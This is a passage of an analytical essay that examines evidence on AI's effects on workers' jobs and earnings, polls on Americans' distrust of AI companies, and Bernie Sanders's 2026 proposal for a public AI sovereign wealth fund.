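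More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against Meta's keystroke-tracking scheme. By June, Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The recording remained on by default, so this was closer to an opt-out than to consent, and employees who asked for an exemption had to identify themselves to the company that decided on their promotions.

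This is the clearest case of people having to produce training data at work, and copyright is almost irrelevant. A mouse click isn't a creative work, so the employee has no copyright in it for the employer to acquire. American companies also have broad freedom to monitor their own computers. Staff who object must rely mainly on their contracts, on privacy rules where they live, or on being hard to replace.

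Most monitored workers are easier to replace than Meta's engineers. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes managers who timed a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients, and warehouse scanners that checked whether workers inspected hundreds of items an hour. Those employers were monitoring speed, not training a model. But an employer that already keeps detailed records of how people work could later train a model on some of those records without installing anything new.

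Employers have a similar fear. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 56% of business leaders worry that competitors will benefit from models trained on their organization's data, workflows or knowledge. Much of that knowledge came from employees. A company can forbid an AI provider to train on it, or choose a provider that promises not to, but the employees who supplied it usually have no such choice.

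### Freelancers after ChatGPT

The best evidence on lost income comes from online marketplaces for freelance work, because they record every job and few freelancers have contracts that would delay the effect. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compares Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT could readily do, such as copywriting and proofreading, with those in less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The exposed group's number of jobs fell by about 2% relative to the others, and its monthly earnings fell by about 5%. Earnings fell by about 9% for freelancers whose work image generators could do. A good record did not protect freelancers, and there were some signs that the best of them suffered most.

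Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured client demand in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, using over a million job posts on a large international marketplace. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for work that relied on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%. These declines are much larger than the 2% on Upwork, but they measure something different. When a client stops posting small jobs, the total number of posts falls, but an established freelancer may keep most of her regular customers. Newcomers would bear more of the loss, and a study of people who already had work would largely miss them.

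Both studies depend on the comparison group. Technology companies were cutting costs in late 2022, and if that reduced demand for copywriters more than for the comparison occupations, the researchers would have wrongly attributed some of the slump to AI. The drop in image work makes this less likely to explain the whole slump, since the image generators came out at different times from ChatGPT. The bigger limitation now is that the studies measured the effect of early programs, which wrote bland prose and drew hands with six fingers. Today's programs are much better, so these estimates are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026.

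Translators faced this problem much earlier. The first version of Google Translate learned from documents that translators had produced for bodies such as the United Nations. The translators had no copyright to assert because they had done the work for their employers. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023. In areas where use of Google Translate grew by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. The paper estimates that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs. Fewer people were able to enter the profession, although the number of translators did not collapse.

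Employees show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of their older colleagues held steady or grew. The economists suggest that AI more easily replaces what people learn from books than what they learn on the job. If they are right, beginners were exposed first because models could learn from published work. By recording experienced staff at their computers, as Meta has done, companies can collect some of the knowledge that has so far protected older workers.

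None of these studies tests whether people lost work because a model was trained on their own material. A generator trained only on licensed pictures could replace the same commissions. Licensing would change who gets paid for the training and might raise the price of the product a little, but it would prevent the loss of work only if many owners refused to license their material.

### Who earns more

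AI can also raise earnings by letting people finish more work. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals realistic writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Suppose a copywriter charges $200 for a piece that used to take five hours. If it now takes three, her hourly earnings rise from $40 to about $67.

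She keeps that gain only if her price doesn't fall. Her clients also know about ChatGPT, and competitors can offer them a discount. At $120 a piece, she is back to $40 an hour and needs five commissions to earn what three used to bring in. Some writers, but not all, will find the extra work, especially if lower prices attract clients who could not afford a professional before. The fall in job posts suggests that there were too few of these new clients in the first months.

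Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and offered higher pay. A freelancer who can do them may be better off. This seems to conflict with the Upwork finding that top freelancers were not protected, but both can be true if the better-paid jobs were also fewer, with more people applying for each.

The evidence for visual artists is promising, but there is little of it on earnings. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, followed users of an online art platform and found that those who adopted image generators produced 25% more work, with viewers 50% more likely to mark a piece as a favourite. Favourites don't measure income, and people who choose to adopt a tool may be those it suits best. Performers have a more direct route to income, since an actor who licenses a digital replica can in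 principle earn from two productions at once. That opportunity will be worth most to famous actors, because a producer who can generate a crowd has little reason to pay for an extra's likeness.

### Fewer jobs and a smaller share

Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. In a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and 7% thought it would increase them. Among Generation Z, adults born from 1997 onward, 81% expected fewer jobs. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave nearly the same answers. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in February and found that 63% expected fewer jobs, which was not significantly different from the previous September. Much of the change may therefore have happened during the summer of 2025.

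People are less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. One of the university's researchers thought people found it easier to predict a harder market than to imagine losing their own jobs. But the difference doesn't need a psychological explanation, because both answers could be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 70% who predicted a harder market would be correct, and so would most of the workers who weren't worried about their own jobs.

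These polls measure expected job losses, not resentment at having trained one's replacement. Someone who thinks self-driving trucks will put drivers out of work could be among the 70% without having any complaint about copyright. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay comes closer to the fear of appropriation. It describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. The pollster who ran them had found in August 2025 that 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat, although that question was about technology in general.

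National accounts partly support the idea that workers are getting a smaller share of income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is everything the country earns from production, including wages, profits, rent and self-employment income.

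AI probably contributed to the fall, but not necessarily by replacing workers. Companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres, which raises the profits of the firms that supply them. Suppose employees received $50 of every $100 of income, and the boom then added 80 cents of profit without changing anyone's pay. The employees' share would fall to 49.6%. Gross income is also measured before subtracting the wear and obsolescence of equipment, so a country that buys many short-lived chips will tend to show a lower share for labour.

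Other evidence counts against blaming AI for most of the fall. The share was around 58% in 1970 and had fallen a long way before ChatGPT. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) attributes much of the earlier decline to sales moving toward very large companies that spend relatively little of their revenue on staff. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the previous two years' range.

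The figure also omits the workers for whom the evidence of displacement is strongest. A freelance illustrator's income counts as self-employment earnings, not employee pay. If she lost every commission to an image generator and nothing else changed, total income would fall while employee pay stayed the same, so labour's measured share would rise slightly.

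## How far distrust of corporate power explains opposition to AI

Many people who expect AI to eliminate jobs think the companies that make it want that to happen. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 American adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share thought they wanted to give themselves more power. Suspicion this widespread could easily be the main reason Americans are wary of AI, although people who distrust the companies may oppose AI for another reason, such as a fear that nobody will be able to control it.

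### Motives and power

The CBS respondents answered yes or no to each motive, so they could attribute both good and bad motives to the companies. While 78% thought the companies wanted more power, 71% thought they were pursuing scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they wanted to make tasks easier. At least 49% must have believed that the companies wanted both more power and scientific progress, since the first two figures add up to 149%.

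Other polls ask about large technology companies in general. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults from July 2026, in which 71% said that these companies had too much power and 2% said too little. The Little Tech Association paid for the survey. It represents about 200 smaller technology companies, including Yelp and the start-up investor Y Combinator, and these companies would benefit if regulators restrained their larger rivals. The association's director concluded that Americans "want competition, not consolidation". Fewer than one in five respondents trusted the largest companies to manage AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, including small businesses.

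The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies, published a poll in which 61% said tech companies had too much influence in Washington. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% named Big Tech and 7% named ordinary consumers and families.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes a June 2026 poll in which 1,002 registered voters chose between Big Tech and big government as the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech led 52% to 47%, whereas big government had led 58% to 35% in 2019. Because voters had to compare the two, the result could change if they came to fear government less, even if they thought no worse of technology companies. Chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022, so they cannot explain any shift before then.

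Fewer polls directly measure whether people trust companies with AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

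People who think large companies have too much power may still like them. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research prepared for the climate campaign America Is All In, includes ratings of individual companies. Google was rated favourably by 78% of respondents and unfavourably by 19%. OpenAI was rated favourably by 29% and unfavourably by 36%, with the rest undecided, and 79% did not know enough about Anthropic to rate it. If resentment of powerful companies turned people against AI, Google, one of the world's largest AI developers, ought to be less popular. However, most respondents were probably thinking of its search engine and maps, which they have used for years.

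### Use rises while opinion falls

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. Opinion of AI worsened over a similar period. Gallup found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% thought it did more good than harm. Just over half thought the good and harm were equal.

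*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, published by the research website Our World in Data) compared five surveys that recruit people at random, and negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser left out polls from online panels that anyone can join, because they can give very biased results. YouGov's panel is open to anyone, so the CBS and Little Tech polls would not have qualified. The Gallup and Pew surveys do recruit at random, and they also found that most people distrust companies on AI, so the general result does not depend on YouGov's method.

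Question wording affects how strong the opposition looks. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) sets out five polls. In September 2026, 77% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". When CBS and YouGov asked that month without giving a reason, 55% said companies should stop or slow down. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked only about speed, and 64% said AI was developing too fast.

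Opinion of AI fell as more people used it, even though users tend to like it better than non-users do. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI used but had never used it. If 60% of non-users and 30% of users had a negative view, and the share of users rose from 33% to 49% without anyone changing their mind, the negative share of the population would fall from about 50% to 45%. The actual negative share rose, so either some people changed their minds or many of the new users were unhappy with AI, such as employees whose managers told them to use it.

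Young adults use AI heavily, and their opinion of it has worsened quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. These changes are consistent with distrust of companies driving opinion, but a worse job market could have caused both, since the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%.

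Over a longer period, trust in companies and opinion of AI match less closely. Gallup found that almost the same share of Americans said AI does more harm than good in 2023 (40%) and in 2026, even though trust in businesses was somewhat higher in 2026. Pew's measure of confidence in companies did not change between 2024 and 2026. If distrust of companies were the main cause of opposition, opinion of AI should have been clearly better in 2026 than in 2023.

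When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, the share who called it innovative or helpful rose from 7% in 2023 to 14% in 2026, and the share who were afraid or called it dangerous fell from 16% to 10%. Whether opinion of AI has worsened depends partly on the starting year and the question, though Pew's trend since 2021 is clearly negative.

### In people's own words

Asking about companies' power suggests the idea to respondents. Open-ended questions avoid this by letting people raise whatever matters to them. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers between March 23 and April 3. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes.

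One respondent, a 39-year-old musician from California, gave almost the whole argument behind this fear of AI companies. He disliked that companies could use artists' past work without paying current artists, and that AI was taking people's jobs and "funneling the money upward". Slingshot did not publish a count of similar answers, so his answer is evidence that some people reason this way without prompting, but not of how many do.

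Slingshot Strategies also named six companies and asked respondents about any strong feelings towards them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and whether companies put profit above the public good. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which suggests that at least some people judge an AI company by what it does. Some of the other questions were leading. One quoted an executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs before asking how this made people feel, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition.

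Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high. Pew asked those who did to give their main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* gives the most common answers, and New Space Economy (2025) adds the figure for jobs. The table compares these answers with responses to questions in which the pollster named the problem.

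| Worry | When a pollster names it | As the main reason for seeing high risks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | About half expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively | 27% |
| Less accurate information | No closely matching question | 18% |
| Loss of control | About 80% say it is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | 17% |
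| Job loss | 79% expect fewer jobs | 9% |
| Privacy | 71% expect their personal information to be less secure | Not among the main reasons reported |
| Companies' power | 78% think companies want more power | Not among the main reasons reported |

Concern about creators' work was not among the main reasons either. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports similar themes in respondents' open-ended answers, including deepfakes and the decline of critical thinking.

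Only 9% of this group gave job loss as their main reason, but that does not mean Americans do not care about jobs, and the last two rows call for the same caution. Pew asked for one main reason, so people's other worries do not appear. Pew also sorted the answers into categories, and some of the people it placed under loss of control may have had companies in mind. One man in that category wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", but because the questionnaire was written, Pew could not ask him whom he wanted to regulate. Still, corporate power is not near the top of the list, where it should be if it were the main source of opposition.

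### Agreement and concern

In a Blue Rose poll, 69% agreed and 17% disagreed that decisions about AI "should not be left alone to a small group of private tech companies". Disagreeing would have meant endorsing control by a few companies, which hardly anyone supports in any industry. People can also agree with a statement they had never thought about before the poll. The result therefore shows what people will not accept, but not that they worry about corporate control of AI or would vote on it.

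Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) uses forced-choice questions, which at least make people give something up. In a survey of 6,594 people on March 11, 58% wanted the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". Another 20% preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating, even if this let them profit while eliminating American jobs. In a second question, 55% said technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% would let them earn whatever the market allows.

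ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked the poll as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, objected that the first question assumes a conflict between workers and companies. The criticism is fair because each option combines two policies, leaving no good answer for someone who wants both generous help for workers and generous incentives for innovation. The 58% includes people who resent the companies' profits and people who would merely tolerate a limit on them for the sake of displaced workers.

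ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. But ITIF was selective too. Blue Rose also asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and only 18% were optimistic, while 39% were pessimistic. People seem to expect the technology to develop well but leave society worse off, although more respondents were undecided on the second question.

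Ranking questions come closer to measuring concern. When Blue Rose asked people which issues were most important, AI came 29th out of 39, though it had risen faster than any other issue in the past year. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, reports in *AI Governance* that Americans broadly agreed that AI's benefits should be shared, but ranked measures to do this well below trust and accountability.

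### Who expects to benefit

The strongest evidence that economic fairness matters comes from a poll YouGov conducted for The Economist on May 9–11, 2026 (YouGov, 2026). It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 69% of this group were pessimistic about its long-term effects. Among people who thought shared gains were likely, 55% were optimistic. Since 51% of the whole sample was pessimistic, these figures imply that only about 19% of those who expected shared gains were pessimistic.

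Pessimism about AI differed by about 50 points depending on whether people thought everyone would benefit from it. The gap was smaller for worry about jobs. Among people who were very worried about losing jobs that their families depend on, 74% were pessimistic, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. So a person's view of whether everyone will benefit predicts their general opinion of AI better than worry about their own household does.

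It would be a mistake to conclude that pessimism would fall by 50 points if companies found a convincing way to share their profits. There are at least three ways to explain the connection:

- People doubt that the gains will be shared, and this makes them pessimistic about AI.
- People are pessimistic about AI for another reason, such as a fear of losing control of it, and therefore expect few gains for anyone.
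- Something else, such as political loyalty or a gloomy view of the economy, causes both answers.

The second explanation is more plausible than it may sound, because the question asked both whether AI would create gains and whether those gains would benefit everyone. Someone who thinks AI is useless will say that shared gains are unlikely, even if they have no complaint about how companies divide their profits. The third explanation has some support in Blue Rose's finding that 64% of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite". Someone who already believed this about banks and drug companies would probably apply it to AI without learning anything about the industry.

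### Distrust of companies or fear of AI

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences statistically, using a 2023 survey of 1,098 Americans. They applied regression, which estimates how closely two answers are related among people who are alike in other measured respects, such as age, income and political views.

People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers are spread) in trust went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support. When the researchers accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the figure fell by about half, to 0.14. Perceived danger had a much stronger connection with support, at 0.49. For a ban on the most advanced systems, the connection with trust disappeared.

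This could mean that distrust matters less than fear. If people who distrust OpenAI conclude that its products must be dangerous, and therefore want a slowdown, then distrust is the original cause, and taking perceived danger into account hides part of its effect. If people instead fear AI first and come to distrust the companies that build it, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which came first.

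Bullock and colleagues also defined trust broadly, combining general trust in companies, belief that developers put safety above profit, and belief that developers can control every current and future version of an AI. Someone who thinks AI executives are honest but doubts that anyone could control a machine smarter than its makers would score lower on trust, even though that doubt has little to do with corporate power.

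Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant connection between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI was risky and people who knew more about it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, list other factors associated with Americans' level of concern, including experience with chatbots, trust in science, gender, and whether people prefer caution to unrestricted innovation.

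Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary policies. The policies varied in three features: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. Because these features were assigned at random, differences in people's choices must come from the features themselves. Putting safety first instead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a policy by 12 percentage points. Putting government in charge instead of companies raised it by only about three points.

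That experiment varied who regulates AI, which is not quite the same as who owns it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the owner of an AI system, or how the owner obtained the training data, and then measured opposition to AI. Researchers could fairly easily describe the same image generator to everyone, but tell some people that a large company owns it and others that a public university does, and tell half of each group that the artists had agreed to the use of their work for training. If distrust of companies explains most of the opposition, the university's generator should be much more popular. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, gives people different videos about AI and different information about capital before asking about regulation and redistribution, but its results are not yet public.

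Experiments on AI art provide some indirect evidence. People judged AI art less morally acceptable after learning how it is made, but dislike of companies does not explain the bias that Avery and Schuster found against AI-made advertisements.

Blue Rose measured how much different campaign messages raised support for a Democratic candidate for governor. A promise to keep people in charge of important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights added 1.9 percentage points. A message accusing AI systems of copying artists' work "without consent or pay" added 1.3 points. Two messages attacking Big Tech over data centres each added 0.6 points. The attacks on Big Tech were the least effective of these four messages, but the differences are small and the messages differed in much more than whom they blamed.

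In its other presentation, Blue Rose reported that populist videos about AI won more support for Democrats than videos on any other topic. The sample script helps reconcile the two results. It attacks "mega-corporations" but also guarantees viewers a new job, free health care and protection from losing their home. It opens by claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF said had no credible basis. Viewers could be moved by the guarantees or the frightening number and pay little attention to the corporations.

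People also distinguish between uses of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans surveyed expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, but only 19% expected a positive impact on the economy. Many of the same companies are involved in both, so general distrust of them cannot explain the difference. Doubt that they will share the profits might explain it, since people may still expect to receive new medicines.

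### Republicans and Democrats

Suspicion of AI companies is almost as common among Republicans as among Democrats. In the CBS poll of May 2026, 75% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. But the parties differed much more on whether companies should slow down or stop developing AI. When CBS and YouGov asked in September, 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats said they should. Many Republicans must therefore believe that AI companies are after power and still want them to continue at the present pace or faster. Some may think it matters more to stay ahead of China, which AP-NORC found to be a higher priority for Republicans than for Democrats, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

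Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were level by 2025, and in June 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans.

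Pew's questions about confidence offer a possible reason:

| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, in the US government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats, in the US government to regulate AI | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans, in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats, in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% |

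Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. Democrats lost far more confidence in the government than in the companies, which suggests that much of their new concern is about who is supervising AI. Distrust of corporate power may still contribute to that concern. In the Tech Oversight Project's poll, 54% of respondents thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put the companies' interests first. Democrats who believe this may see distrust of the government and distrust of the companies as the same thing.

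### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Half of them were more concerned than excited in June 2025, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg helps show whether caution about AI goes together with distrust of companies, because the seven countries differ on both:

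| Country | Prefer safety to innovation? | Whom people prefer to be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany, United States | Yes, most strongly | Government |
| Brazil | Yes, less strongly | Companies, slightly |
| South Africa | Yes, less strongly | No significant preference |
| India | Yes, modestly | No significant preference |
| China | No significant preference | Government |

Wanting caution about AI and wanting to take power away from companies do not always go together. In the study, people in Britain, Germany and the United States were cautious and opposed letting companies regulate themselves. But Brazilians wanted safety first and slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology companies, while Chinese respondents preferred government control without a clear preference for safety.

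The comparison is limited because people were choosing between companies and their own government. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research showing that people favour private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technologies. A Brazilian who would rather leave AI to the companies may have little trust in them but expect even less of her government.

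## Proposals to give the public a share of AI companies

Licence fees and union contracts mostly help people who own a work or belong to a union. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed giving the American public half of every large AI company in the country. His bill would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds assets for a country's people. Sanders wants the fund to spread the companies' wealth and give the public a say in what they do. Most rival proposals would achieve only one of these aims.

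### How the bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies in newly issued shares instead of money. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company, so an engineer who owned 1% would then own 0.5%.

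Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make raising money more expensive. If an investor bought 20 new shares in the company that now has 200, she would normally hold 20 out of 220, or 9.1%. Under the bill, the fund would also get 20, so she would hold 20 out of 240, or 8.3%, and would offer less for the shares.

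The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that combine AI with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate the two, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would have to approve them. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the Senate majority leader would write four of them and the Speaker of the House the other three. Both would have to consult the other party's senior committee members about five of the seats, but not about the chair or vice-chair. No more than four commissioners could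 belong to the same party.

The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would no longer control it outright. The commission would cast the fund's votes and choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one that every other shareholder opposed. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

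### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a year

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office used June 2026 share prices to estimate the fund's value and suggested that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The table divides the money among about 340 million people. It also shows what would happen if share prices halved, and what a 5% stake in the same companies would pay. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a stake of that size.

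| Public stake | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7 trillion | about $20,600 | about $1,030 |
| 50%, if share prices halved | $3.5 trillion | about $10,300 | about $515 |
| 5% | $700 billion | about $2,060 | about $103 |

The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on goods such as health care, education and housing. It doesn't guarantee anyone a fixed sum, and Congress could spend all of the money on hospitals and send out no cheques. Alaska, which has shared its oil money with residents since 1982, paid each of them $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

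It is also unclear where the cash would come from. A fund that holds shares receives money only when the companies pay dividends or when it sells some of the shares. To give the fund $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on shares they had been given, which is true but does not explain how the fund would get the money for the $1,000 payments.

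The bill would not require the fund to sell shares. But if the fund sold enough to cover the full 5% every year, it would lose its veto in the first year. After 14 years, it would have sold about half its holding, and its stake in the companies would have fallen from 50% to about 24%. Unless the companies became very profitable, the public could not have both the money and the control from these shares for long.

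BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee on June 18, the day Sanders introduced it. The bill does not appear to have moved since. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders made his case in a New York Times essay that month. The argument of Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, has three premises and a conclusion:

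1. AI companies built their models from work that people had made over generations.
2. Most of those people gave no permission and got no pay.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
4. The public should therefore own part of the companies.

The premise about how companies built AI is true of chatbots and image generators, which would be useless without training data. But Stability AI gathered the same kind of data and still fell far behind OpenAI, so data cannot account for all the companies' wealth. The bill also covers businesses that owe much less to writers and artists, such as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips and is worth about $5 trillion. If Sanders's estimate includes Nvidia, more than a third of the fund would come from that company. Sanders could answer that Nvidia would sell far fewer chips if there were no writing to train models on, but the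 same reasoning would give the public a claim on the power stations that supply AI data centers.

According to the bill's findings, AI is a public resource and a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work behind it. The premise that companies took this work without permission or pay is mostly right, though News Corp licensed its articles and many volunteers wrote Wikipedia under a free licence. But that premise is hard to reconcile with the idea of a public resource. Taking work that belonged to the public wronged no particular artist, whereas if the artists owned it, the companies owe them, and sending a cheque to every American is a strange way to pay that debt.

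Sanders could avoid this problem by basing his claim on material that nobody owns. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or styles, and these make up much of what a model learns. The public might reasonably claim a share of the wealth that comes from them. But textbook publishers and law firms also profit from facts and ideas without giving the public shares, so Sanders would need to explain why AI companies are different. The best explanation is probably their scale, but that is an argument for taxing very large profits in any industry.

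Supporters of the bill often compare it to the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Selling oil also depletes it, whereas training a model on books does not use them up. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a public fund can work than that the public already owns something in OpenAI.

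### A fee or a share

Even if contributors deserve payment, they may not deserve shares. Most suppliers charge a price for what they provide. An electricity company that powers a data centre, for example, sends a bill and gets no part of the profits if the model succeeds. Shares usually go to people who risk their money or accept lower wages in return.

The best reply is that the artists, unlike the electricity company, had no chance to negotiate. Greg Rutkowski might have accepted a small fee in 2021, held out for a share, or refused. There is precedent for making an unauthorized user give up some of the gains, since American copyright law sometimes lets an owner claim the profits an infringer made from her work. But the owner has to win a case first, and she can recover only profits connected with the infringement. Sanders's tax would apply even if courts decided that all the training was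 fair use.

Shares have a practical advantage over fees because nobody has to set a price in advance. Nobody knows how much a painting adds to a model, and a price set today could look absurd in five years, whereas a shareholder's return rises or falls with the company. Collective licensing has a similar advantage if the fee is a percentage of revenue, and it can direct the money to creators. Under the Sanders plan, Karla Ortiz, whose pictures helped train Stable Diffusion, would receive the same amount as someone who had never drawn anything. She would also gain no right to refuse the use of her work in future training, and the fund's directors would not be required to promote creators' rights.

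### Why Americans, and why half

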